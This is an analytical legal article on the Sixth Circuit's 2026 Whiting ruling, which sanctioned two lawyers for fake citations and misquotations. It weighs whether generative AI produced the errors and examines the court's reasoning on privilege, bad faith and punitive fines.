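The record is the set of documents filed in the trial court, and lawyers on appeal cite it by document and page. Three entries concern claims that the cited parts of the record do not support. Egli cited a paragraph of Whiting's complaint for the claim that people had to park on highways and streets, but that claim is not in the paragraph. Irion cited an exhibit to show that fear of retaliation had kept another person from suing the city, but nothing in the exhibit supports that. He also wrote that McDonough had clearly rejected the claim that the mayor's statements were false. The document and page he cited do not match each other, and neither supports what he wrote.

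The other four entries concern quotations in Irion's reply brief on the council meetings. He quoted the city as arguing that Whiting had waived his objection to the fees "because he did not file any response", and called that statement "a lie". The city had actually argued that Whiting did not *timely* file one. In the suit over the cancelled show, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee recorded that Whiting answered the defendants' first fee motion after McDonough had denied it as moot. He did not answer their second, filed on 1 November 2023, but weeks after the deadline he asked McDonough to strike it.

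Irion could have given a good answer to the waiver argument without misquoting anyone. In the companion opinion, Bush rejected the argument because McDonough had considered the merits of the fee motions anyway.

Bush found that two longer quotations Irion attributed to the city's brief were not in it either, and that Irion had misquoted a footnote from his own opening brief. The misquoted passage cites the fee order as entry 57 in the record and Whiting's opposition as entry 37. Those are the numbers from the suit over the cancelled show; in the suit over the council meetings, the fee order is entry 44. Irion seems to have copied material from one appeal into the other, so some of the words he attributed to the city may come from its brief in the other appeal. Bush did not report comparing the quotations with that brief.

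Bush treated one misstatement as the most important, though it is not in the appendix. In No. 25-5424, the appeal over the 2022 show, Egli argued that McDonough had imposed sanctions *sua sponte* (on his own initiative), with "no warning that § 1927 was at issue". But the defendants had asked for fees under that section, in a memorandum with a heading that named it. Bush wrote that this single misstatement changed the analysis, because the whole argument was that Whiting had received no notice. Because of this and the fake citations, he held that the appeal was frivolous as argued, meaning that its arguments were frivolous even if better ones might have existed.

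McDonough's order gives further reasons to doubt the objection. In January 2023, three weeks after Irion sued, the defendants asked him to withdraw the complaint and warned that they would otherwise seek Rule 11 sanctions. They sent a draft motion in March. Whiting later filed a response to the fee motions and another to the extra evidence McDonough had requested on the amounts. Irion could have objected more narrowly that he himself had not received the fee motions, since they came at least four months after he withdrew as Whiting's lawyer and he was the one who had to pay under section 1927. Bush did not discuss whether Irion had received them. Even if he had not, McDonough did not act on his own initiative.

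The last two entries in the appendix come from the replies to the show cause order, which Irion and Egli wrote after the judges had accused them of citing fake cases. Both lawyers cited four rules and statutes for the claim that a federal judge had to sign the order, but none requires that. Irion also quoted the phrase "unconstitutional delegation of judicial authority" and cited Article III, section 1 of the Constitution, which does not contain it.

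### Whether AI wrote any of it

The lawyers' silence about generative AI is weak evidence of whether they used it, because they also left the other questions in the show cause order unanswered, including who had written the briefs. Bush did not attribute any entry in the appendix to AI. In a footnote on hallucinations, he described what tends to happen "when AI is used" but did not say that it had happened here. He came closer to treating *Whiting* as an AI case when he wrote that his conclusion matched those of courts that had punished "the misuse of AI". He did not need to decide whether the lawyers had used AI, because he held lawyers responsible for reading and verifying every citation, whatever its source.

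The best evidence of AI use is in Egli's brief. Like typical hallucinated citations, *Jones* and *Berg* combine the name of a real lawsuit with citation numbers that belong to something else or to nothing. Egli could not have copied the *Jones* reference from a correct source, because the decision was never printed in the Federal Reporter. The invented *Fox* quotations also resemble chatbot output, because they are short and fluent and each supplies a point Egli needed.

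A person could still have made all of these errors. A lawyer working from disordered notes can attach one case's numbers to another case's name. The serial number in *Berg* might be a placeholder that somebody forgot to replace, although a drafter would have little reason to give a placeholder an exact date and page. A typing error would be enough to explain the false statute number.

Irion's briefs show more signs of a person at work. In four of the six *Adcock-Ladd* entries, the introduction to the quotation has the same stray space before a comma, so someone evidently pasted the passage from brief to brief. A chatbot would be unlikely to misspell *Alvarez*, and the confusion of record numbers looks like careless copying. Irion also had a history of misdescribing documents, having filed his inaccurate account of the ARD trust papers in September 2021, more than a year before the release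 of ChatGPT. But pasting explains only how the *Adcock-Ladd* sentence spread, and a chatbot could have written the first copy. Attributing a correct principle to a real but irrelevant case is a typical error both for chatbots and for lawyers who remember a rule but not its source.

On this evidence, a language model is the most likely source of *Berg* and *Jones* and a plausible source of the *Fox* quotations. For most of the other entries, carelessness or overzealous advocacy explains the error at least as well. The evidence does not show who used the model, even for Egli's brief, because the judges suspected that someone other than the named lawyer had written some of the briefs.

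Many reports were less cautious about linking the case to AI. The City of Athens wrote of "fabricated legal authorities" and did not mention AI, but Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026), a legal news report, and the law firm Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* both presented AI as the cause in their headlines. The news outlet SAN's *Is it real or is it AI?* used the case as an example in a report on lawyers who rely on AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees*, a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, had a neutral headline but appeared under the label "AI in Court".

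The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* opened by describing the ruling as the first time the court had addressed cases "hallucinated by artificial intelligence". But it later noted that Bush had only hinted at AI use, and that the court presumably did not know whether the lawyers had used it.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the ruling as *Incident 1447*. The entry links to four reports, including the same blog post on two sites and a Reuters story headlined "US appeals court fines lawyers $30,000 in latest AI-related sanction". The summary is cautious about AI's role, noting that the lawyers reportedly did not answer the court's question and listing the systems involved as unknown. The entry's title calls the fake citations "alleged", although the court had found them fake and listed them one by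 one. But an automated classification on the same page gives AI as the main cause of the harm, so a researcher who counted incidents by that field would include *Whiting* as an established case of AI failure.

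## The order to explain and the lawyers' reply

The judges began checking the citations because the city's lawyers suggested, in a footnote on page 22 of their brief in No. 25-5424, the appeal that Egli handled, that the citations in Whiting's briefs were not legitimate. In July 2024, the same three judges had upheld the dismissal of the suit over the cancelled show. When a case returns to the Sixth Circuit, the original panel decides whether to keep it or leave it to random assignment, and Bush and his colleagues kept this one. Another of the city's briefs mentioned two related appeals, so the judges read the briefs in those too and consolidated all three appeals on 28 August 2025. They then ordered Irion and Egli to show cause why the court should not sanction them.

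### The seven instructions

The order contained seven instructions. Honest answers would have settled most of what remains uncertain about the briefs.

| Instruction to the lawyers | What an answer could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Explain why the court should not sanction them for citing fake cases | An innocent cause, or an admission |
| Supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority cited in the three appeals | Which authorities do not exist, such as *Berg* |
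| Highlight the material quoted from those authorities | Which quotations are invented, such as the *Adcock-Ladd* sentence |
| State who wrote the briefs in each case | Whether the lawyer who signed a brief had written it |
| State whether anyone had ghostwritten all or part of the briefs | Whether Irion, a client in Egli's appeal, had drafted the brief that Egli signed |
| State whether they had used generative AI to write the briefs | Whether hallucination was a likely source of the errors |
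| Explain how they had checked the citations | Whether nobody had looked, or somebody had found errors and filed the briefs anyway |

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel ordered copies of the cited decisions and received invented excerpts. The demand for database copies guarded against this, because Westlaw and LexisNexis cannot supply a decision that does not exist.

The instruction about checking was relevant to how much blame the lawyers deserved. Citing a case after finding that it is missing deceives the court, which is worse than carelessly failing to look it up.

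Courts usually worry about ghostwriting when a lawyer secretly writes for someone who has no lawyer, as Irion had done for Whiting. Bush wrote in a footnote that he saw no reason to limit the rules to that situation, because the true author can also escape responsibility when another lawyer signs. This is debatable, since a lawyer who signs a brief is answerable for it, and law firms routinely have junior lawyers draft briefs that a senior colleague signs.

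### The replies

Irion and Egli each filed a reply, but neither followed the instructions. They wrote that the order was "void on its face" because it lacked the signature of an Article III judge, a federal judge with life tenure under the Constitution. They also wrote that the order was "motivated by harassment of the Respondent attorneys" and reflected illegal private communications within the court.

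Irion had responded to an earlier show cause order in a similar way. In his petition about the suspension, he wrote that McDonough had repeatedly admonished him for "refusing" to admit or deny the allegations in that order. His defense was that the earlier order alleged no facts. That defense would not have worked against the Sixth Circuit's order, which asked for copies of cases and for facts such as who had written the briefs.

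Bush did not treat the claim of harassment as a legal objection. The false citations gave the judges an obvious reason to ask their questions, whatever they thought of the two lawyers. He found four objections in the rest of the replies.

### Local Rule 46

Irion and Egli argued that the show cause order violated the Sixth Circuit's Local Rule 46, which sets out how the court suspends, disbars or otherwise disciplines lawyers. In a later petition to the Supreme Court, Irion said the order began attorney discipline without the protections that the local rules require.

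Bush answered that the rule itself leaves the court free to impose sanctions within a case. The order had cited Rule 38 and *Chambers v. NASCO*, which authorize such sanctions, and had not opened a disciplinary case.

This answer is right, because only the chief judge can suspend or disbar a lawyer from practice before the Sixth Circuit, so the panel could do neither. At the end of the case, the panel sent its opinion to the chief judge, who could consider separate proceedings under the rule. The lawyers had some reason to see the order as the start of a disciplinary case, because disciplinary investigators ask the same kind of questions about ghostwriting. But they could have objected to particular questions on that ground and still supplied the copies.

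### Privilege

Irion and Egli claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine excused them from complying with the order. Both let lawyers withhold material from a court. The privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client about legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers what a lawyer prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes and drafts, so that opponents cannot learn the lawyer's thinking.

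Bush rejected the claim in one short paragraph. He accepted that a court may not force a lawyer to disclose notes, earlier drafts or legal advice unless someone has waived the protection, but he wrote that the order required none of these. He said that questions about whether and how the lawyers had checked the citations did not concern conversations about legal advice or call for work product "of any kind". He cited a 2002 Sixth Circuit decision on the scope of the doctrines, from litigation over Columbia/HCA Healthcare's billing practices, but nothing about AI or checking citations.

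Lawyers have read this paragraph differently. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the court held that judges can order lawyers to disclose their use of AI without breaching either doctrine. Rafael McLaughlin, writing for the law firm Reminger, read the ruling more narrowly, as one about procedural questions on cite-checking.

The blog is right about the result, because Bush rejected the privilege objection to the whole order, which included the question about AI. McLaughlin describes the reasoning more accurately, since Bush explained only why questions about checking citations were permissible. A later judge can therefore rely on *Whiting* to ask whether a lawyer used AI, but the opinion gives little support for asking more than that.

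Bush's conclusion is sound for most of the seven instructions. Published decisions are public, and the briefs had already named the ones the lawyers relied on. The name of a brief's author reveals no legal advice. A yes or no on whether a lawyer used generative AI identifies only a tool, much like saying whether the lawyer searched Westlaw, and reveals nothing about strategy.

The instruction to explain how the lawyers had checked the citations is harder to defend as broadly as Bush did. A full account might reveal which arguments a lawyer doubted, or which cases the lawyer read but chose not to use. But Irion and Egli could have said who looked up the citations, in which database and when, without revealing this. Bush also held that Rule 38, like Rule 11, imposes a duty to present arguments with a proper basis in law and fact. Judges could hardly enforce that duty if they could not ask what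 a lawyer had done to meet it.

In *United States v. Farris*, another case from 2026, the Sixth Circuit asked a lawyer named Howe a broader question about AI, "whether and to what extent" he had used it in his trial court filings. Howe admitted using it for both of his appeal briefs. He said that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, to create a first draft of the main brief, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He had done the same for the reply brief. In the passage of the ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced, the judges faulted him for not verifying the output but said they appreciated his timely response and candor. His answer suggests that a lawyer can explain a good deal about using AI without producing the drafts.

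A demand for a lawyer's prompts or the chatbot's output would raise a more serious privilege problem. In *Mata*, Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT showed which argument he wanted to make and that he was still looking for cases to support it. Such prompts resemble a lawyer's notes, and output that the lawyer then edits resembles an early draft. Bush listed both notes and drafts as protected. A court could answer that the chatbot's words are not the lawyer's own thinking, or that the lawyer gave up confidentiality by typing into an outside company's service. Bush did not have to consider either argument because the panel had not asked for prompts or output.

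Under the crime-fraud exception, courts can obtain privileged communications that further a crime or fraud. Irion says McDonough relied on this exception in the suspension case to obtain privileged documents. He complains that McDonough raised it himself when the prosecutor had not, treated his own suspicions as enough to justify it, and left Irion to prove that it did not apply. The *Whiting* panel did not need the exception for the questions it asked.

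Both commentaries predict that the ruling will lead to more questions of this kind. McLaughlin thinks it could embolden courts to look more closely at how lawyers prepare their filings. The Sixth Circuit has no local rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, but the blog says trial judges in the circuit may now order disclosure even where nobody is seeking sanctions. Privilege would probably not prevent this if judges asked only whether a lawyer had used AI, since the answer is no more confidential in an ordinary case than in a suspicious one. They would still need a reason to ask, which in *Whiting* was the false citations.

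### Private communications

Irion and Egli claimed that the order resulted from several ex parte communications (those between a judge and one side of a case in the absence of the other).

Bush did not answer this objection directly, but his explanation of why the judges suspected ghostwriting addresses much of it. McDonough's decision that Irion had ghostwritten filings for Whiting was on Bloomberg, LexisNexis and Westlaw. Irion had also appealed that decision to the Sixth Circuit, so it was on the court's docket. Bush wrote that nobody should be surprised that the judges had found out. Their other suspicions came from the city's footnote and the briefs, all of which were in the court file.

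The seven instructions can all be explained without a private conversation, and Bush described no evidence from the lawyers that one took place, though that does not rule one out. The lawyers had also complained of communications "within this Court", but judges may discuss a case with each other and with their staff.

### The clerk's signature

Irion and Egli objected most strongly that the court's clerk, rather than a judge, had signed the order. The clerk customarily signs the Sixth Circuit's orders, and the court had told the two lawyers on 2 June 2025, in appeal No. 24-5886, that the clerk's signature did not make an order void.

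The judges invited the city and its officials to respond to the show cause order, and Irion and Egli asked the court to strike that response. The judges refused, in an order that the clerk signed. The lawyers then filed an "objection and appeal", claiming a right to have judges review their request. The clerk told them to refile it because it did not comply with the local rules. They asked the panel to make her accept it and accused her of practicing law unconstitutionally. The judges denied that request too, in another order that the clerk signed.

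Irion next asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus or prohibition, an order that compels a lower court to do its duty or stops it from exceeding its powers. SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on January 05, 2026* (2026), an online list of new Supreme Court filings, gives the six questions in his petition, No. 25-785. He asked whether the clerk may draft and enter substantive orders, whether such orders are valid if they do not name a judge who authorized them, and whether she may deny a request for judges to review her orders. He also asked two questions about her authority to issue the show cause order and, last, whether the practice unconstitutionally delegated judicial power.

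The Supreme Court denied the petition on 9 March 2026, four days before the Sixth Circuit imposed the sanctions. It had denied an earlier petition, *In re Murphy*, in 2025. Bush attributed both petitions to Irion and Egli and wrote that they had demanded an end to clerk-signed orders.

He cited the two denials to support the practice, but they are weak evidence that it is lawful. The Supreme Court grants these writs only in exceptional circumstances and can refuse one without deciding whether the petitioner is right about the law. Bush's better answer was that the judges had personally drafted the show cause order and reviewed every motion from the two lawyers. He also noted that neither lawyer had cited any authority forbidding a clerk to sign a court's orders.

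Irion's narrower complaint, that the orders did not identify an authorizing judge, is stronger. If he described them correctly, a reader could not tell from the orders alone that judges had made the decision, and the court could have prevented the argument by naming the judges. The clerk had also rejected, on formal grounds, the lawyers' request for review by judges, so they had some reason to be suspicious. But the judges ruled on the motion that followed, and a missing name would not make their decision the clerk's. The lawyers could have answered the seven instructions under protest and preserved the objection for later review. They refused, and Bush treated their defiance as a reason for a heavier penalty.

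## Why the court imposed these penalties

Irion and Egli did not answer the judges' questions, so the court had to decide on sanctions from the briefs and the two hostile replies. Bush wrote for a unanimous panel that included Jane Stranch and Eric Murphy. The court imposed the fees and costs under Rule 38 and the fines under its inherent authority, and the two powers have different requirements.

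### Frivolous appeals under Rule 38

The show cause order gave the lawyers the notice and chance to respond that Rule 38 requires. Under the rule, an appeal can be frivolous as filed, frivolous as argued or both.

An appeal is frivolous as filed when no argument could win it, for example because the trial judge was plainly right or the appellant had waived the right to appeal. An appeal is frivolous as argued when the appellant's arguments are frivolous, or when the appellant distorts the record or misstates the law, even if a better brief could have made a respectable case. Bush gave the example of an appellant who insists that a complaint stated a valid claim, when the trial judge had granted summary judgment. That argument fails even if the complaint was sound, because summary judgment depends on the evidence.

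Bush held that the Whiting appeals were frivolous as argued, but he declined to call them frivolous as filed because he thought some legitimate case law might have supported reversal. In the companion opinion, for example, he noted Whiting's argument that McDonough should not have used a state statute to award fees for defeating federal claims. If the judges had agreed, they would have had to reverse at least part of the awards. Bush could have been harsher about Whiting's motions asking McDonough to step aside. In two of the appeals, those motions were identical to one that McDonough had denied in the suit over the cancelled show, and the same three judges had upheld that denial in July 2024.

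Bush also considered whether fake citations could be evidence that an appeal is frivolous as filed. They could be, if a chatbot is more likely to invent a case when no real one supports the point. But in *Whiting*, real support sometimes existed. Irion could have cited *Christiansburg*, a real Supreme Court decision, for the point he supported with the invented *Adcock-Ladd* quotation.

Rule 38 refers to a frivolous "appeal" and does not mention frivolous arguments, so it could be read to cover only hopeless appeals. Bush answered that judges decide the questions the parties bring them and do not look for better ones. The narrower reading would require judges to build the best possible case for a lawyer who had misled them, then test whether it could have won. Precedent also supported him, including 1991 decisions of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. Under his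 reading, a court can penalize a lawyer for a dishonest brief even if an honest one might have won the appeal.

Bush gave two grounds for his finding. The first was Egli's false claim that McDonough had imposed sanctions without warning, which affected only the appeal over the 2022 show. The second was the fake cases, for which he relied on Castel's reasoning in *Mata* that a fake opinion is not existing law and gives no reason to change the law.

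He accepted that some of the cases in the briefs were real and some of the legal points correct, but he did not think this excused the lawyers. He quoted *United States v. McGee* (2025), in which an Alabama trial judge emphatically rejected the idea that real authority for a point cancels the harm of a fake citation, and he wrote that a single fake case can be enough for a sanction. Under Rule 38, courts also consider the appeal as a whole, so they may penalize an appellant who makes a few respectable arguments if most of the briefing is frivolous.

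Castel's reasoning fits *Berg*, which does not exist. It fits the invented *Morgan* quotation less well, because the rule Irion stated there is existing law and only the quoted words were false. Misrepresenting a real decision can also make an appeal frivolous as argued, and that is the better ground for the two appeals Irion handled, since his briefs cited no nonexistent authority. Bush wrote later in the opinion that the misconduct made the appeals "almost entirely frivolous", but he did not work out how much of the briefing was frivolous. His appendix lists individual faults without showing how much of each argument depended on them.

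### Bad faith and inherent authority

Rule 38 does not provide for fines. In *Chambers v. NASCO*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to use their inherent authority when the written rules are not "up to the task". Bush concluded that Rule 38 was not up to the task, but acknowledged that the Sixth Circuit seldom uses its inherent authority.

He did not discuss Rule 46(c) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which lets an appeals court discipline a lawyer for unbecoming conduct or for breaking a court rule. Some appeals courts have fined lawyers under it. The rule might have given these fines a firmer basis, but relying on it would have strengthened the lawyers' objection that the judges had begun a disciplinary case without following the local rules.

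A court must find bad faith before it can impose penalties under its inherent authority, and the Sixth Circuit uses a three-part test for bad faith. The court developed the test to decide when a plaintiff's lawyer must pay the other side's legal fees, and Bush applied it to fines for conduct on appeal.

The case must be meritless, at least in part. Bush had already decided this in finding the appeals frivolous.

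The court had to find that the lawyers knew, or should have known, that their filing was meritless. Bush wrote that any reasonable lawyer should realize this when the only authority available is "a figment of imagination". That overstates the facts, because the briefs also cited real cases and he had just said that real law might have supported reversal. He needed to show only that a database search would have told the lawyers that the authorities they cited did not support particular arguments, and the appendix supports that.

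The lawyer must also have had an improper motive, such as harassment or delay. Bush found one because Irion and Egli had used the courts to try to force a result the law did not allow. He added that when the judges gave the two lawyers a chance to explain the citations, the lawyers attacked the order instead.

### Improper purpose or carelessness

The finding of an improper motive is open to challenge, because every frivolous argument seeks a result that the law does not allow, whether the lawyer invented the law or failed to check it. In *BDT Products v. Lexmark* (2010), from which Bush took the test, the Sixth Circuit required something more than knowingly pursuing a meritless claim. If a fake citation were enough to prove improper motive, asking about motive would add nothing to the test's other two questions.

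A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's answer into a brief may believe the cases it cites are real, as Schwartz apparently did at first in *Mata*. Some errors in the Whiting briefs also seem to result from haste. Irion gained little by inventing a quotation for a rule the Supreme Court had already stated, or by citing the record numbers of the wrong lawsuit.

The best reply is that carelessness may explain how the errors got into the briefs, but not what the lawyers did afterwards. The city warned them in a footnote, and the court told them what to look for when it ordered them to show cause. Either lawyer could have searched for *Berg* in a few minutes and withdrawn it. Instead, they fought the order up to the Supreme Court. Castel reasoned similarly in *Mata*. On this view, Bush had good grounds for finding bad faith, more from the lawyers' refusal to correct the briefs than from the fake citations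 themselves.

Bush could also have relied on harassment, a standard example of an improper motive, but he did not do so at this step. At the end of the opinion, he wrote that Irion and Egli had made a coordinated effort over five years to harass the city. In the companion opinion, however, he described this as a campaign by Whiting and Irion, so the harassment would have supported a finding against Irion more clearly than one against Egli.

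Courts disagree about whether judges must find bad faith before using their inherent authority. James McNair, a prisoner whose lawsuit had been dismissed, petitioned the Supreme Court on this question, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review Dismissal Of Inmate's 'Malicious' Suit*. His petition said that four federal appeals courts require bad faith, three do not, and the Sixth Circuit and two others have decisions on both sides. In *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), McNair's lawyers argued that the Eleventh Circuit had let judges dismiss a whole case without finding bad faith. They warned that if negligence were enough, judges could use this power against anyone who missed a deadline or made a clerical error. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

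Ten days after the *Whiting* ruling, it also declined to hear a complaint that judges were upholding sanctions on the "mere talismanic recitation" of the words "bad faith", according to Fed Circuit Blog's *ThermoLife International LLC v. BPI Sports, LLC*. Neither refusal settles the law. *Whiting* reaffirms the bad-faith requirement in the Sixth Circuit, which gives lawyers who make honest mistakes some protection from fines.

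### The penalties

| Penalty | Main legal basis | Who owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable legal fees for all three appeals | Rule 38 | Irion and Egli jointly | The city and the other defendants |
| Double costs for all three appeals | Rule 38 | Irion and Egli jointly | The city and the other defendants |
| A fine of $15,000 each | Inherent authority | Each lawyer separately | The Sixth Circuit's registry |
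| Referral to the chief judge for possible discipline | Local Rule 46 | Not a payment | Not a payment |

Joint liability means the defendants can collect the whole amount from either lawyer. Bush gave the defendants seven days to file an account of their fees and costs, and the lawyers another seven to object. A lawyer who could not afford to pay had to file a sealed affidavit about his finances.

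Courts often limit a fee award to the expenses caused by the frivolous part of a case. Bush awarded the full fees because he thought the misconduct ran through the briefing as a whole. To support this, he listed badly formatted citations, an inadequate record and many drafting errors alongside the misrepresentations, although he had left ordinary sloppiness out of his count of fake citations. He also wrote that Rule 38 would have allowed him to award whatever the defendants' lawyers had charged, reasonable or not, but he ordered only reasonable fees.

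Double costs are the most Rule 38 allows. Bush chose them to send "the loudest message" about such conduct, but they probably added little compared with the legal fees.

The court imposed the fines for the harm the briefs did to it. Judges rely on briefs to narrow the issues and lead them to the relevant facts and law, but the Whiting briefs were so unreliable that the court had to check every citation. Bush added that the court would now have to verify everything the two lawyers wrote, and that their clients would suffer because judges would view their cases with skepticism.

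Bush gave two reasons for setting each fine at $15,000: the misconduct had extended over three cases, and fake citations kept appearing in other courts, which showed that smaller fines were not working. Each fine is three times the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*, but Bush did not say he had calculated it that way. He also did not cite evidence that a $15,000 fine would deter lawyers better than a $5,000 one.

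### Aggravating factors

Bush listed four further reasons for severity, without saying how much each one contributed.

The appeals challenged sanctions, so the lawyers had committed new misconduct while contesting a finding of earlier misconduct. This applies most directly to Irion, whom McDonough had ordered to pay fees in all three suits. Egli had only represented Irion and Whiting in one of the appeals.

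Both lawyers had already been disciplined for lack of candor. Egli was censured in 2017, and McDonough suspended Irion while the lawyers were still briefing these appeals. Irion's challenge to the suspension was pending when Bush relied on it, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the suspension less than seven weeks later.

Irion and Egli had also defied the show cause order. Bush cited Supreme Court decisions going back to 1874 for the rule that people must obey even a mistaken court order, and can face contempt for disobeying it even if a higher court later overturns it.

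Finally, Bush pointed to the disrespect in their replies to the order. Most people caught citing fake cases had apologized, he wrote, while Irion and Egli had scolded the court and accused it of "a vast conspiracy to harass them". eDiscovery Today's *Vast Conspiracy Accusations Lead to Severe Sanctions in AI Hallucinations Case* (2026) emphasized this factor most, but it was one of several. Bush had also relied on the same replies to find an improper purpose, and he treated the lawyers' refusal to answer as a separate factor.

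### Harsher steps the court could have taken

In a footnote, Bush wrote that the judges "could have gone much further". Other courts had dismissed cases over similar conduct. A federal judge in Alabama had removed lawyers from a case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, and a court in Wyoming had withdrawn a lawyer's temporary permission to appear there.

The chief judge had to decide on any suspension or disbarment, but the three judges could have dismissed the appeals. Dismissal would have penalized Whiting, and Bush chose not to sanction him because there was no evidence that he had taken part in the misconduct. The judges decided his appeals on their merits instead.

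The judges could also have held the lawyers in contempt for ignoring the show cause order. Bush thought this unnecessary, given the message the other penalties sent. He therefore also avoided the procedures that come with contempt, and the most serious legal objection to the fines arises from this.

### A punitive fine without criminal procedures

The order calls the fines "punitive sanctions". The Supreme Court has twice held that a court cannot punish through ordinary civil procedure alone.

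In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court reviewed $52 million in fines that a Virginia judge imposed on a union for violating an order about its conduct during a strike. The Court distinguished civil fines, which compensate someone or pressure a person into obeying, from criminal fines, which punish past conduct. A fixed fine that a person cannot reduce or avoid by complying is criminal, so the union had a right to a jury trial. The Court has allowed judges to impose petty fines for contempt without a jury, but it did not decide in *Bagwell* how large such a fine can be.

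*Goodyear Tire v. Haeger* (2017) brought this distinction closer to the facts of *Whiting* because it concerned inherent authority rather than contempt. A family sued Goodyear over a motor home accident they blamed on one of its tires, and the company withheld test results. The trial judge ordered Goodyear to pay $2.7 million, everything the family had spent on lawyers since the company's first dishonest answer. The Supreme Court set the award aside. It held that a court using its inherent authority and civil procedures can make a party pay only the legal fees that the other side would not have paid without the misconduct. To add a separate punishment, the court would have to provide protections like those in a criminal case, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

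The fees in *Whiting* are fairly safe from this objection because they can rest on Rule 38. If they rested on inherent authority alone, Bush's decision to call the appeal "frivolous as argued" would cause a problem. He accepted that an honest appeal might have been possible, and the city would have had to pay its lawyers to answer that too, so it would have incurred much of the bill without the misconduct. The Supreme Court took its test for fees in *Goodyear* from *Fox v. Vice*, the decision to which Egli attributed three invented quotations.

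The fines are harder to defend. Each is a fixed sum, payable to the court, for past conduct, and neither lawyer could reduce it by complying. Bush cited *Bagwell* only to show that the judges could have used contempt, and he did not cite *Goodyear*. He did not mention a hearing on the sanctions, an independent prosecutor, or a standard of proof. He cited *Shepherd v. ABC* (1995) for the power to impose fines, but in that case the appeals court in Washington, D.C., required clear and convincing evidence before a judge could use that power. The appeals court in New York went further in *Mackler Productions v. Cohen* (1998), requiring criminal protections for a $10,000 punitive sanction imposed under a court's inherent authority.

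Bush offered a partial answer when he wrote that fines should reimburse the court for its time. But he did not estimate the hours spent or their cost, and his two reasons for the amount concern the extent of the misconduct and deterrence. One could also read the passage about punishment in *Goodyear* as a side remark, because the Court was deciding only how much of the family's legal bill the company had to pay. Judges fine lawyers under Rule 11 without criminal procedures, and it may seem odd if appeals judges cannot do the same, but Rule 11 expressly authorizes a penalty payable to the court and Rule 38 does not.

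The best reply is that a prosecutor and a stricter standard of proof would have made little difference to the finding that the citations were false. Anyone can look up the cases and compare the quotations, and the lawyers did not offer to prove that the citations were genuine. These protections could have mattered in deciding who wrote each brief and why it contained errors. In a criminal case, a court cannot treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, but Bush relied partly on the lawyers' failure to explain the citations to find bad faith.

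On balance, the objection to the fines is stronger than any of the four that Bush found in the lawyers' replies. The judges could have reduced the risk by tying the fines to the hours the court spent checking citations. Lawyers elsewhere still raise the issue. Fed Circuit Blog's *Lowe v. ShieldMark, Inc* records a petition to the Supreme Court on whether a sanctions award was punitive under *Goodyear* because only timing linked it to the misconduct. Gorod (2026) argues in *In Re Trump CAC Brief*, written for an advocacy group, that courts may use civil sanctions against fraud on the court. Even if she is right, *Goodyear* limits how far such a sanction can go beyond compensation.

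### Equal penalties for different conduct

Irion handled two of the appeals and Egli handled the third. Bush nevertheless fined them the same amount, partly because the misconduct spanned three cases. He also made each liable for the fees in all three, but did not explain why Egli should pay for appeals in which he had filed no brief.

An equal fine is easier to justify than equal liability for fees. Egli's brief has far fewer entries in the appendix than Irion's, but it alone cites authorities that do not exist, and it makes the false claim about notice, which Bush considered especially important. A judge could reasonably think these faults were as serious as Irion's longer list.

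The best argument for making both lawyers pay all the fees is that they refused to say who had written the briefs. The judges therefore could not divide the blame, and it would be unfair to let either lawyer benefit from that uncertainty. Irion was also a client in Egli's appeal, so he had a personal interest in that brief. Their replies to the order made the same arguments and cited the same four mistaken authorities, and Bush treated their later motions and Supreme Court petitions as joint efforts.

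This reasoning better supports holding Irion responsible for Egli's brief than holding Egli responsible for Irion's. Irion had ghostwritten filings before and had a direct financial interest in the result. Bush described no evidence that Egli had helped with the briefs in the other two appeals, and he declined to sanction Whiting because he had no evidence that Whiting had taken part. By the same standard, Egli should have owed fees only for his own appeal unless the judges found that he had worked on the others. Because the liability is joint, Egli could end up paying Irion's share if Irion cannot.

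### What the ruling means for lawyers who use AI

LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) said the ruling may be one of the most significant by an appeals court on fabricated citations. McLaughlin was struck that the court combined compensation, punitive fines and a disciplinary referral in one decision, because it rarely uses its inherent authority. He thought the severe penalties were justified because lighter ones would have trivialized conduct that undermines trust in lawyers' arguments.

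The judges applied existing rules and did not treat AI as a special case. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog stressed that the court did not reject using generative AI for research or drafting. The opinion puts less emphasis on the dangers of poorly supervised AI tools than McLaughlin suggested in writing that the court had highlighted them.

For a lawyer who uses AI, the difference between the two powers matters more than the size of the fines. As Bush read Rule 38, a lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot could still have to pay the other side's fees and double costs, though probably not a fine. A lawyer who admits the mistake promptly and withdraws the citation therefore has a much better chance of avoiding a fine, but may still have to pay the other side's fees and costs. McLaughlin similarly advised lawyers to answer show cause orders promptly, fully and respectfully.

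The ruling is less clear about how much checking it requires. Bush quoted a California appeals court, which said in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that no filing should contain a citation that the lawyer has not personally "read and verified". McLaughlin took this literally, which would mean that a senior lawyer could not rely on a colleague's check of the citations, although many firms work that way. The judges did not have to decide whether such a check would be enough, because neither Irion nor Egli claimed that anyone had made one.

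### After the ruling

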